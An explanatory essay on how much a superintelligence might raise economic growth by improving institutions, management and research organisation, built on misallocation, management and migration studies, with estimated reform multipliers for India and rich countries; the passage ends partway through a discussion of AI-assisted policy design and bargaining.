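# Could superintelligence speed up economic growth by reorganising society and science, and by how much?

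## The claim, and how a one-time improvement becomes a growth rate

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans, and groups of humans, at nearly all cognitive work. Economists and AI forecasters who study how it would affect economic growth usually picture it as a very large supply of extra workers or scientists. It might also raise growth through reorganisation, which here means getting more output or discovery from the same people, machines and research spending by arranging them better, through improved laws, markets, firms and research methods. Few authors have tried to estimate how much growth reorganisation could add, and most of the relevant evidence comes from growth economics, political economy and the study of science.

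Institutions are the laws, customs and organisations that set what people may do and what they gain by doing it. Examples include patent law, limited companies, planning permission, peer-reviewed research grants and promotion by seniority. Bad institutions can cause misallocation, which means that labour, capital or land is used where it produces less than it would elsewhere. For example, a law may stop a farmer from selling land to a more productive neighbour. Institutions also set transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and writing and enforcing agreements. If a commercial court takes six years to rule, some firms will not sign contracts that would have benefited both sides.

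The Cato Institute's *GDP Is Good, Actually* defines real gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, as the inflation-adjusted value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth in output. If labour earns 60% of income and capital 40%, then 1% more labour accounts for about 0.6% more output and 1% more capital for about 0.4%. TFP can rise for many reasons, such as engineers building a better turbine or a port authority no longer making loaded ships wait for a signature.

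### Three routes from AI to growth

AI could raise growth by adding workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set out this automation route in detail in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. An economy cannot quickly produce more people, but it can produce more chips, so once an AI system can do a person's job, investment can expand the workforce just as it expands the stock of machinery. They estimate that each human-equivalent AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, their model gives growth above 30% a year if the economy invests about a fifth of its output, even without technological progress. This literature calls growth in world output of 30% a year or more explosive growth. The result depends on an uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and they concede that with an estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they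 used. Even partial automation may have a large effect. In GATE, a simulation model that Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes, growth may pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks.

AI could also add researchers. More research produces more ideas, ideas raise TFP, and the extra output pays for more AI researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this loop can make growth accelerate even though new ideas get harder to find. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, found a much smaller effect by 2030. Even in a scenario where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, its effect on research adds well under 1% to labour productivity, because physical tasks limit how much research can speed up. They think this is probably a lower bound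 because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

Reorganisation makes better use of the workers, machines and researchers that already exist. A superintelligence would have to do a lot of thinking to design a better bankruptcy law or a better way of choosing which experiments to fund, but the gain comes from what everyone else can then do. Gains from reorganisation would therefore usually survive if someone switched the AI off. The bankruptcy law would still move assets out of failed firms, whereas an automated warehouse would stop. There are exceptions, such as a market that a superintelligence clears minute by minute, which would need the AI to stay on. But because most of these gains don't depend on the AI's continued work, the size of the AI workforce is a poor guide to how large they would be.

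Two quantities describe the possible gain. The reform multiplier, M, is output after institutional reform divided by output without it, once the reform has had its full effect. An M of 1.5 means the economy is 50% larger than it would have been without reform. The research multiplier, m, is the factor by which reorganisation increases the discoveries made from the same research inputs.

Most growth models include neither number. Modellers can count workers and researchers and put a price on them, as Erdil and Besiroglu do with their $15,000, but organisation has no comparable unit. Improvements in organisation are counted in TFP, and the models treat their productivity term as a product of research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations this term grows with research spending, while Korinek and colleagues define theirs as the stock of ideas. Some models also assume good organisation from the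 start. Korinek and colleagues assume competitive markets in which labour or capital does each task, depending on which is cheaper. Displaced workers take time to find new jobs, but the model otherwise contains no misallocation for a superintelligence to correct. Korinek and colleagues list political economy among the forces they leave out.

Erdil and Besiroglu touch on institutions briefly. After arguing that a growing AI workforce would produce explosive growth, they give some weight to accounts that treat institutions as more fundamental, such as those of the economists Douglass North and of Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. They infer that one should have less confidence in the effect of simply scaling up the labour force. They do not discuss in that passage whether AI might itself improve institutions.

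In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, considers machines that do everything people do at a hundred times the speed. Whatever "scientific breakthroughs, new products, or social reorganizations" the next thousand years would have brought could then arrive within ten. He adds that some kinds of development may be hard to split into parallel tasks, and that aspects of governance are among the things that might stay in fixed supply and hold growth down. Introducing Trammell's July 2026 report on the limits of parallel work, Epoch AI calls the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine the work of many virtual researchers a missing parameter in models of an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI). That ability is a form of organisation, and a model that leaves it out cannot be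 used to estimate how much a better arrangement of the same researchers would be worth.

### Two opposed intuitions

One intuition is that better organisation takes cognitive work, which AI will soon make plentiful. Somebody has to notice that a rule does harm, draft a replacement, foresee how people will game it and check the results. Few people do this work now, and fewer do it well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists "tools for unprecedented levels of coordination, cooperation, and competent governance" among the possible benefits of advanced AI. The economist Paul Romer gives a reason to think that many improvements remain to be found in *Compound Rates of Growth*, an Econlib encyclopedia entry that does not mention AI. He writes that growth happens when people rearrange resources in ways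 that make them more valuable, and he gives special importance to "meta-ideas", ideas about how to support the production and spread of other ideas. His examples are the patent, the research university and the competitive research grant. Each was once new, and he thinks that only a failure of imagination could persuade anyone that the list is complete. The blogger Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that AI could also spread know-how that no single employee of a firm possesses. Using cameras and sensors throughout a plant, it could learn the many small tricks that make one producer better than its rivals, which would let lagging firms catch up.

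An opposing view is that a lack of intelligence is not what limits growth. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, an essay of October 2025, points out that humanity already has more cognitive ability than ever before, and argues that the binding constraint is how that ability interacts with the material and social world. An engineer at an AI company had suggested that advanced AI would bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, and that the obstacles are political, including armed water sellers and residents who resist higher charges. In a later essay for Persuasion, *AI Can’t Deal With the Real World*, he draws on a decade of teaching cases about Hyderabad and Dhaka. History gives this view some support. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards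 follow?*, recalls that American growth slumped in the 1970s, even though an economist at the end of the 1960s might reasonably have predicted that growth in the leading economies would double. At that time education was expanding fast, computers were cutting the cost of calculation, and engineers were using computers to design better ones.

The two positions agree on more than it seems. Fukuyama's water example depends on a wide gap between how cities supply water and how they could, and reorganisation would exploit exactly that kind of gap. He also grants that a superintelligent machine might understand the politics, but denies that understanding would give it any way to overcome them. The disagreement is therefore about whether a good enough analyst, bargainer and designer can get opposed people to agree to a change that would leave them better off on the whole. Harford's history bears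 on this less directly, because only a small part of the extra brainpower of the 1960s went into redesigning institutions. The slump is therefore better evidence against a simple link from brainpower to growth than against the value of better organisation.

### Level effects and growth effects

Even if superintelligence greatly improved how society and science are organised, the effect on growth would depend heavily on whether the gain came once or kept coming. Erdil and Besiroglu use the economist Robert Lucas's distinction between level effects and growth effects. A level effect makes the economy larger once, so growth is faster only while the change takes hold. A growth effect raises the growth rate for good, or at least for a very long time.

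If an economy with an output of 100 grows at 2% a year and a reform with M = 1.5 takes full effect over ten years, output after ten years is about 183 instead of 122, and growth averages about 6% over the decade. Growth then returns to 2%. Fifty years after the start, output is 404 instead of 269, still 50% more. If growth instead rose permanently from 2% to 3%, output would take about 42 years to overtake that of the reformed economy. After a century, though, it would be 2.65 times what it would have been at 2% growth, while the reform would still multiply output by 1.5.

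Most reorganisation produces a one-time rise in output, because a badly placed worker can move to the right job only once. A single improvement to research may work the same way. In the type of growth model that Korinek and colleagues use, a one-time rise in research input raises the long-run level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate. Growth stays higher for longer only if improvements keep arriving. Romer's meta-ideas arrived in a series: the patent in the seventeenth century, the modern research university in the nineteenth and competitive grants in the twentieth. If a superintelligence could find a reform worth M = 1.2 every ten years, it would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth until such reforms ran out.

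The 1.8 comes from a simple conversion. Let g be the growth rate without reform, and let M(t) be the ratio of reformed to unreformed output at time t, which starts at 1 and reaches M after T years. Growth with the reform is then g plus the rate at which the natural logarithm of M(t) rises. That logarithm goes from 0 to ln(M) in T years, so the average addition to annual growth is

ln(M) / T.

The average does not depend on the path that output takes in between. The table gives the addition in percentage points a year.

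| Reform multiplier (M) | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |

The growth added by a one-time improvement depends as much on how quickly it happens as on its size. Quadrupling output over 20 years adds the same to annual growth as doubling it over 10. A doubling spread over 50 years adds only 1.4 percentage points a year, which a statistician could easily mistake for a good period of ordinary growth. Quadrupling output, an M of 4, is also a very large claim. According to *The Greatness of Growth and the American Dream*, from the Washington think tank AEI, real GDP per person in the United States rose from $20,330 in 1950 to $86,118 in 2024, measured in 2024 dollars. That increase, a little more than fourfold, took 74 years of new technology, new capital and more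 schooling, with growth averaging just under 2% a year.

A historical case falls in the middle of the table. According to Romer's Econlib entry, income per person grew by almost 6% a year in China between 1975 and 2000, and by 1.8% a year in India between 1950 and 1975, when India kept foreign ideas and firms out. A gap of that size, held for 25 years, makes income about 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been. The comparison is crude because it covers two countries in different periods. It is also weak evidence about rich countries, because China started far behind, could copy what others had already worked out, and, according to Romer, owed much of its growth to foreign investment.

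Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. Being twice as rich in 15 years means growth of 4.7% a year, and being ten times as rich means 16.6%. (The formula ln(M)/T gives 4.6% and 15.4% because it treats growth as continuous, while they compound once a year.) Many people who would accept a forecast of 16% growth without much thought would hesitate at a tenfold rise in income. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. Their figures are for total growth, whereas ln(M)/T is an addition to growth that would have happened anyway, so an economy already growing at 2% needs a reform multiplier of only about 1.5 to double in 15 years.

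A very rapid level effect can produce explosive growth for a time, as Erdil and Besiroglu show with a model of automation. In their model, AI performs 90% of tasks at almost no cost and people must still do the other 10%. With a middling assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, output rises a hundredfold. By the formula above, that increase adds 46 points a year to growth if spread evenly over ten years, or 15 points if spread over 30. Reorganisation is less likely to reach the threshold of 30% a year, because its multipliers are likely to be far smaller. With background growth of 3%, world output would need an M of about 10 within a decade to average 30% a year. The largest entry in the table, an M of 4 over ten years, gives about 18%.

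Averages don't show how the extra growth varies over time, however. New rules and methods seldom take hold everywhere at once. A few places try them first, many follow once the results are visible, and the last holdouts adopt them slowly, so the share of the economy that has adopted them, S, follows an S-shaped curve. If the logarithm of output rises in proportion to S, and S follows the standard logistic curve, the reform adds ln(M) × k × S × (1 − S) to growth at any moment, where k sets the speed of adoption. This addition is close to zero when almost nobody or almost everybody has adopted the reform, and it is largest when half the economy has adopted it.

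If M = 2 and adoption goes from 1% to 99% in 20 years, the reform adds an average of about 3.4 percentage points to annual growth. It adds only 0.3 points at the start, 2.6 after five years and 8.0 after ten, and then the additions shrink symmetrically. Roughly four-fifths of the whole gain comes in the middle ten years. Projecting the current rate forward would therefore underestimate the reform at year five and badly overestimate it at year ten. Moll and Imas make a related point about AI in general: if growth is still low in the early years, it has to be faster later to reach the same level. The shape of the curve also affects whether growth counts as explosive. With M = 4 and ten years of adoption, growth averages only about 18% a year, but it stays above an annual rate of 30% for about two and a half years in the middle.

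### What GDP misses

All these figures refer to real GDP, which can diverge from what people care about, partly because official statistics largely leave out cooking and care at home, leisure, health, and software that people use for free. GDP would therefore miss some of the benefits of reorganisation. If a simpler tax code meant that households no longer had to pay a tax adviser, the advisers' fees would drop out of GDP until the advisers found other work, and the leisure time households gained would not be counted.

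Trammell describes a deeper problem that better data would not solve. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending, so a good that takes 20% of spending and grows by 1% adds 0.2%. This would measure prosperity consistently if everyone had the same tastes and divided a large budget in the same proportions as a small one, but people do neither. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year, until someone invents the string quartet, whose supply grows by 1% a year. As people shift their spending towards music, GDP growth falls towards 1%, even though they have as much food as before and music as well.

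GDP still tracks prosperity well, he writes, when one compares countries in the same year or one country at different dates, but the link is weak between different possible futures. A reform multiplier makes this last kind of comparison, between an economy with the reform and the same economy without it. Where a reform mostly yields more of the same goods, say because land passes to better farmers, GDP is a fair measure of M. Where it changes what people make and buy, the measured M could be too low or too high, and a society might gain a great deal from better organisation with little effect on its measured growth rate.

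## How much output is lost to bad institutions

Economists have tried to set an upper limit on the reform multiplier, M, in two ways. Some estimate how much output would rise if a particular problem were removed, such as capital stuck in the wrong firms. Others compare countries and try to work out how much of the gap in income their institutions explain. The estimates for firms and managers draw on records from many thousands of factories, while those for migration and housing depend more on models. Economists have long disputed cause and effect in the comparisons between countries.

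### Labour and capital in the wrong firms

Suppose two firms have the same technology, but one has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank, while the other has to borrow from informal lenders at high interest. The connected firm keeps buying machines until the last one earns very little. The other firm stops while one more machine would still earn a lot. Total output would rise if a machine moved from the connected firm to the other. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) uses an example like this to introduce a way of measuring misallocation across a country's factories.

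They measure revenue productivity, which is a plant's revenue divided by a weighted bundle of the labour and capital it uses. In a market without distortions, a plant that earns more per bundle than its rivals expands, and its price falls as it sells more, until an extra bundle earns no more there than at its rivals. Plants in the same narrow industry should therefore end up with equal revenue productivity, even if some are technically much better than others. If one plant earns twice as much per bundle as another in its industry, something is probably keeping the first too small or the second too large.

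When the logarithms of revenue productivity and technical productivity both follow a bell curve, the loss has a simple form:

ln(TFP) = ln(TFP with no distortions) − (σ/2) × variance of ln(revenue productivity).

Here σ measures how easily buyers switch between the products of different plants, and Hsieh and Klenow set it at 3. In the United States in 1997, revenue productivity at the 90th percentile of plants was 3.3 times that at the 10th. A bell curve with that spread has a variance of about 0.22, and removing it would raise TFP by about 38%. Their full calculation, which does not assume a bell curve, gives gains of 30–43% for the United States, depending on the year. The gains are 86–115% for China and 100–128% for India.

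Hsieh and Klenow admit that this exercise "heroically makes no allowance for measurement error or model misspecification". They give more weight to a comparison with the United States, where faulty records and ordinary adjustment costs also create gaps between plants. If China and India had only as much dispersion as the United States, manufacturing TFP would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. Output would rise by more, because higher productivity makes new investment worthwhile. After that investment, a 30% gain in TFP would raise Chinese manufacturing output by 67%, and a 59% gain would raise India's by 153%. The results are sensitive to σ. If σ is 5, still within the usual range of estimates, India's gain from removing every gap is 230% rather than 128%.

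Some of the measured gaps look like the result of bad institutions. Revenue productivity in China's state-owned plants was 41% lower than in private domestic ones, as one would expect if subsidies kept weak plants open. Allocation in China also improved by about 2% a year between 1998 and 2005, which may account for a third of the growth in industrial TFP. But ownership, age, size and region together explain less than 10% of the variation in revenue productivity in China and less than 5% in India, so a reformer who knew the total loss would still not know which rules caused most of it. In India, allocation seems to have worsened between 1987 and 1994, even though many reforms began in the late 1980s.

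Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, tested how much of the apparent loss comes from bad data. For example, a plant with true revenue of 100 whose records always overstate it by 50 looks unusually productive. If the plant doubles in size, its inputs rise by 100%, but its recorded revenue rises by only 67%, from 150 to 250. So if such errors are common, the plants with the highest measured revenue productivity should also be the ones whose recorded revenue responds least when their inputs grow.

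This pattern is strong in the American data. In the tenth of plants with the lowest revenue productivity, a 1% rise in inputs came with a 1.05% rise in revenue, compared with only 0.54% in the highest tenth. The drop in India was much smaller, from 1.09% to 0.88%. Before correction, the potential gain from perfect allocation averaged 123% in the United States and 111% in India, which would make American manufacturing the worse organised. After correction, the figures were 49% and 89%. On the corrected figures, better allocation gives American manufacturing an average productivity advantage of 25% over India's. That is well below Hsieh and Klenow's 40–60%, although the two studies cover different years and treat the data differently.

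Even 49% is probably too high. The correction removes errors of a fixed amount but leaves in those that grow in proportion to the plant's size, and it counts the normal costs of adjustment as distortions. When Bils and colleagues tested it on simulated plants resembling American ones, it overstated the true distortions in every period. For 2006–2013 it attributed about a quarter of the variation to distortions, when the true share in the simulation was under 2%. Klenow (2022), in slides reviewing the field, notes that much of the dispersion persists over time. This makes slow adjustment a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out bookkeeping errors, which can also last for years.

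Some of the remaining gaps are unavoidable or deliberate. An article from the Stone Centre about the same research gives transport costs as an example of a gap that reform would not remove. It adds that laws making it easy to hire and fire may help firms but take away job security that workers value. A government that kept job protections would have a lower M, but would not necessarily be making a mistake.

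### Managers who do not use known methods

Reallocation takes each firm's productivity as given, but many firms could produce more with the resources they have. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested this with an experiment on large textile firms near Mumbai. The experiment covered 17 firms with 28 plants, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA). Consultants spent about a month assessing the plants and recommending changes. In 11 firms chosen at random, they then spent four more months helping managers make the changes. They concentrated on 38 standard practices, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording quality defects every day and paying bonuses for good work.

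Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year. Quality defects fell by about half, and the researchers estimated that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. The firms were among the largest 1% of Indian manufacturers, and no law had stopped them from adopting these practices earlier. The researchers tentatively attributed the delay to a lack of information, since managers had never heard of some of the practices and didn't expect others to be profitable.

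The experiment covered only seventeen firms, but random assignment makes it better evidence of cause than a survey would be. Much of the improvement lasted. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, went back nine years later and found that the original experimental plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted. A World Bank blog post by one of the researchers reports that the share of practices in use was still 19.7 percentage points higher in treated plants than in control plants. Many practices had spread within firms, but few had spread from one firm to another. Good methods evidently don't spread through an industry just because they are profitable, and firms can lose them when managers leave.

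Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, estimated how much management contributes to TFP gaps between countries. They scored management at more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries on a scale from 1 to 5. Using the Indian experiment and their own survey data, they assumed that an improvement of one standard deviation raises TFP by 10%. Raising Greek management to the American level would take an improvement of 1.3 standard deviations, which would add 13% to Greek TFP, about a third of the 37.5% gap between the two countries.

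On average, differences in management account for about 30% of a country's TFP gap with the United States, though the share ranges from 20% to 50% under other methods. The share is largest in rich countries, at 52% for France and 49% for Italy, and falls to 10% in Ghana and 6% in Zambia. Bloom and his co-authors suggest that poor countries face much greater obstacles than weak management. For example, a well-run factory still loses output when the power fails. The figures also assume that a standard deviation of better management has the same effect on productivity everywhere, which evidence from a few textile plants in one city cannot establish.

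Rich countries have weak managers too. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) reports a two-wave survey of 35,000 American manufacturing plants, in which management practices account for more than 20% of the variation in productivity. About 40% of the variation in practices was between plants in the same firm. National laws can't explain why one plant is better run than another with the same owner, so changing those laws would probably not recover much of the output lost to weak management.

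### Borders and building land

Border controls can keep workers in places where they produce much less than they could elsewhere. In a 2011 survey of research on emigration, Michael Clemens argued that removing these barriers would probably add more to world output than removing all remaining barriers to trade and investment.

The very large gains in some models depend on people moving between countries on a scale far beyond anything in modern history. Suppose the world has 100 workers. Fifty live in poor countries and produce 1 unit each, and fifty live in rich countries and produce 4 each, so world output is 250. If ten workers moved from poor countries to rich ones and became as productive as the people already there, output would rise to 280, a gain of 12%. If all fifty moved and did the same, output would rise by 60%.

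They also depend on why workers in rich countries produce more. Migrants gain most of the difference by moving if the reason is the country's firms, courts and infrastructure, but much less if it is workers' schooling and skills. Large inflows might also change the institutions that made the destination productive, for better or worse. In Klaus Desmet, Dávid Nagy and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg's (2018) model of the world economy, firms innovate more where the local market is bigger, so migration towards productive places also speeds up technological progress over the longer term. Nobody has been able to check a model like this against a real case of worldwide free movement.

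Gains from migration belong in a global estimate but don't fit well in a single country's M. If a nurse moves from Ghana to Canada and earns five times as much, world output rises and she is better off, but Ghana's GDP falls.

Limits on building can have a similar effect within a country. If a productive city allows few new homes, rents rise and workers take less productive jobs elsewhere. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti (2019) calculated that housing restrictions in cities such as New York and San Francisco had held back American growth substantially. Bryan Caplan found an arithmetic error that made their estimate too low, but Brian Greaney later reworked the model and found a far smaller effect than the published one.

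The reasoning holds even if the estimate is wrong, and simple arithmetic gives rough limits on the gain. If new housing let 5% of American workers move to cities where they produced 30% more, national output would rise by 1.5%. If 20% of them moved, it would rise by 6%. A much larger gain would require either an enormous number of workers to move or very large differences in what the same person can produce in different cities.

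### Comparing whole countries

Adding up known losses leaves out those that economists cannot yet measure, such as the output of a factory that nobody built because an official might have seized it. Comparisons between countries could in principle capture these losses too. But rich countries can afford better courts and civil servants, so good institutions may be partly a result of high income.

In 2001 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson proposed a way to isolate the effect of institutions on income. They argued that colonial powers tended to set up regimes for extracting wealth in places where many early European colonists died of disease, while in places where colonists survived, they settled and built institutions that protected property. These institutions often outlasted colonial rule. If settler deaths affect income today only through institutions, economists can use differences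 in those death rates to estimate the effect of institutions on income. The three economists found a very large effect.

Edward Glaeser and co-authors objected in 2004 that settlers also brought their schooling and skills, which could explain the later prosperity just as well as institutions. They also criticised the measures of institutions, because a low risk of expropriation may reflect the choices of the current ruler, even a dictator, rather than any lasting limit on power. David Albouy (2012) found that many of the settler death rates had been taken from a neighbouring country, and that some rates for soldiers on campaign were compared with rates for soldiers in barracks. When he allowed for these problems, the link between settler deaths and institutions became too weak to support a reliable estimate.

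In 2019, Acemoglu and Robinson, with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo, compared countries that had become democracies in recent decades with similar countries that had not. They allowed for the fact that democratisation often follows an economic slump. Income per person rose in the new democracies over the following decades. This evidence doesn't depend on colonial records, and it concerns a reform that many countries have carried out. The estimated gain is worth having but small compared with the income gap between rich and poor countries.

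This work supports the conclusion that institutions affect income, possibly a great deal, but it doesn't give a reliable value for M. Even if institutions did cause most of the gap between Ghana and France, some of their effect would have come through generations of schooling and investment, which a reform could not supply at once.

### Why the gains do not simply multiply

Multiplying the separate gains together would overstate the total, because several of them overlap. The country scores that Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen use give large firms more weight than small ones, so a country can score badly because its best-managed firms are too small, which is also misallocation. This kind of misallocation accounts for 8% of the management gap with the United States in Tanzania and 94% in Japan. Multiplying the full Japanese management gain by a full reallocation gain would therefore count most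 of the improvement twice.

Fixing one problem can also reduce the gain from fixing another. In the world of 100 workers, reform that doubled output per worker in poor countries would raise world output from 250 to 300, so M would be 1.2. Migration of ten workers alone would make M 1.12. Multiplying the two gives 1.34. But if both happened, 40 workers would produce 2 units each and 60 would produce 4 each, for a total of 320, so M would be only 1.28. Migration would add less after reform because the workers who moved would otherwise have produced 2 units each at home instead of 1.

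One reform can also increase the gain from another. A manager has more reason to improve a plant if a reformed bank will lend the money to expand it. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say whether they outweigh the overlaps.

### Copying the best and going beyond it

Poor countries have more to gain because they can copy what richer countries already do. The 38 practices in the Mumbai experiment were routine in American, European and Japanese factories, and in their main estimates Hsieh and Klenow assume only that China and India allocate resources as well as the United States already did. Something another country has done for decades can almost certainly work, although it may not work in the same form everywhere.

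The same method can't show how much output a country near the front loses to bad institutions. The United States is the benchmark in Hsieh and Klenow's work and has the highest management score in the survey, so its gain from catching up is zero by construction. No one has observed institutions better than today's best. The best institutions have improved before, as Romer's examples of the patent and the research university illustrate, but economists had no way to measure the output of a research university before one existed.

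Theory offers a different yardstick, an economy with no gaps between plants. But by that standard every error in the data counts as a possible gain, which is how American manufacturing came to look worse organised than India's. America's own past may be a better guide. On the corrected figures of Bils and colleagues, American manufacturing allocated resources 15% less efficiently in 2013 than in 1978. If that decline was real, undoing it would raise productivity by about 18%, and would only require American industry to be as well organised as it was in 1978.

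### A range for a poor country

India has the best data among poorer countries. For allocation, a middle estimate is 25%, the corrected American advantage. A low estimate is 10%, near the bottom of the same study's year-by-year figures, and a high estimate is 60%, the top of Hsieh and Klenow's range.

India's average management score is 2.61, slightly below Greece's 2.72 and well below the United States' 3.31. Since closing Greece's gap with the United States is worth 13%, closing India's might be worth about 15%. Subtracting a third for overlap with allocation leaves 10%. The low case uses 5%, and the high case uses the full 17% from the experiment.

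Higher TFP also attracts investment. If capital earns 40% of income, output eventually rises by a factor equal to the TFP multiplier raised to the power of about 1.67 (1/(1 − 0.4)).

| India | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from better allocation | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Gain from better management | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| TFP multiplier | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| M once capital has adjusted | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

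These figures apply results from factories to the whole economy. This has some support for management, since Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen report that countries with well-run factories also tend to have well-run shops, hospitals, schools and government services. Misallocation could be more or less severe on farms or in services than in manufacturing. The table also leaves out corruption, slow courts and unreliable electricity, except where they show up as gaps between plants.

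As a check, IPA puts India's TFP at about 40% of the American level. The middle case would close about a third of that gap, measured in logarithms, and the high case about two-thirds. Closing all of it would multiply TFP by 2.5 and, once investment adjusted, output by about 4.6. Copying could achieve at most that, and only if institutions and management explained the whole gap, with no part due to schooling, health or geography. For a country like India, an M between 1.3 and 3 is defensible, and values near 1.7 seem most likely.

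### A range for a rich country

An upper limit for the United States is the gain if reform removed every known loss. In simulations by Bils and colleagues, the true distortions averaged about two-fifths of what their method detected. Reducing the 49% gain from perfect allocation in the same proportion leaves about 18%, the same as the gain from undoing the decline since 1978. Both figures are uncertain and come from one study.

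Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen estimate that firms at the 90th percentile of management quality are 2.55 standard deviations above those at the 10th. Raising the average plant to the 90th percentile would therefore require an improvement of about 1.3 standard deviations, which would add 13% to TFP. The generous housing example would add another 6%. Together the three would raise TFP by about 41%, and output by nearly 80% once capital had adjusted.

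No reform would achieve all of that. Some of the apparent misallocation reflects transport costs or job security, some management practices would not suit every plant, and the three gains partly overlap. If reform recovered a tenth of the total, measured in logarithms, M would be 1.06. It would be 1.2 if reform recovered a third, and about 1.33 if it recovered half. A rich country further behind the frontier can gain more from the same effort because it can still copy the leaders. In Greece, adopting American standards of management would alone give an M of about 1.2.

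A defensible range for a rich country is therefore about 1.05 to 1.35. A superintelligence might design institutions that take a rich country beyond that range, but no existing economy provides evidence of how far.

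## How a superintelligence could improve rules, markets and organisations

A superintelligence could recover some of this lost output by designing better rules, helping people strike bargains, planning production, staffing firms with copies of itself, or helping opposed groups find a policy they can accept. Researchers have tested small versions of most of these with existing AI, but they have mostly measured simulated welfare, stated preferences and time saved, so any effect on the reform multiplier, M, has to be inferred.

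### Designing and testing rules

A government can rarely try out a tax before passing it. It has data on how people behaved under earlier rules, but people behave differently once the rules change. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. When Britain taxed windows, for example, some owners bricked them up. A forecaster who multiplied the tax rate by the existing number of windows would have overestimated the revenue.

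Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tried to get round this problem by letting simulated taxpayers and a simulated government learn together. The taxpayers are programs that gather materials, trade and build houses in a small virtual world. They differ in skill, and each learns by trial and error to balance after-tax income against work. The government is a program that sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every simulated year and shares the revenue equally. It can observe trades but not skills, and it learns to raise a measure of social welfare. Each side's learning changes the problem the other has to solve, so the researchers first trained the taxpayers under random taxes.

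In a very simple economy, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez already gives the best tax, the planner found nearly the same rates. In one version of the richer world, with four taxpayers, its taxes scored 8% higher than the Saez formula on average welfare and 12% higher on equality multiplied by productivity, even though the taxpayers had learned to exploit the tax system. But the researchers chose these measures, so the gains do not imply an M of 1.08 or 1.12. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the taxes depends on the choice of welfare measure and on people responding only in the ways the model allows.

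Zheng and colleagues write that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the simulated taxpayers adapt to every new tax, but they can adapt only through the actions that a programmer gave them. Unlike real taxpayers, they could not hire an accountant, move abroad or campaign for repeal. The researchers also warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy, and in a companion paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), they do not endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking.

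Newer simulations use language models instead of these simple programs. In 2025 Seth Karten and co-authors built an "LLM Economist" with up to 100 simulated workers, whose incomes and backgrounds matched American census data. Its planner also beat the Saez formula on the chosen measure of welfare, but the workers still decided only how much to work. Joon Sung Park and co-authors (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then used the transcripts to simulate them. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. This is good evidence that a model can describe what people already think. It is harder to predict how people would respond to a tax that has never existed, because their response depends partly on avoidance schemes that nobody has yet invented.

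Simulations can still narrow down the options before a trial with real people. In 2022 Raphael Koster and co-authors at the AI company DeepMind trained a system to divide the proceeds of an investment game among simulated players that imitated human ones. When they tried its rule on new human players, most voted for it over the alternatives. A superintelligence could test thousands of possible housing or bankruptcy laws in simulation and recommend a handful for local trials. This would probably avoid many bad reforms, but the trials would take as long as builders and lenders take to respond.

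### Cheaper bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market is costly. A manager can tell an employee what to do next without finding a supplier, agreeing a price and writing a contract each time. In 1960 he argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree on the efficient outcome whoever held the legal right. Suppose a workshop's noise costs the clinic next door £100 a day, and soundproofing costs £60 a day. The workshop will pay for soundproofing if the clinic has a right to quiet. If the workshop has a right to make noise, the clinic will pay it between £60 and £100 a day to install the soundproofing.

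Suppose instead that the noise costs 500 neighbours 20p a day each. The total harm is the same, but few people would spend an evening negotiating over 20p. AI agents could negotiate for all of them at almost no cost.

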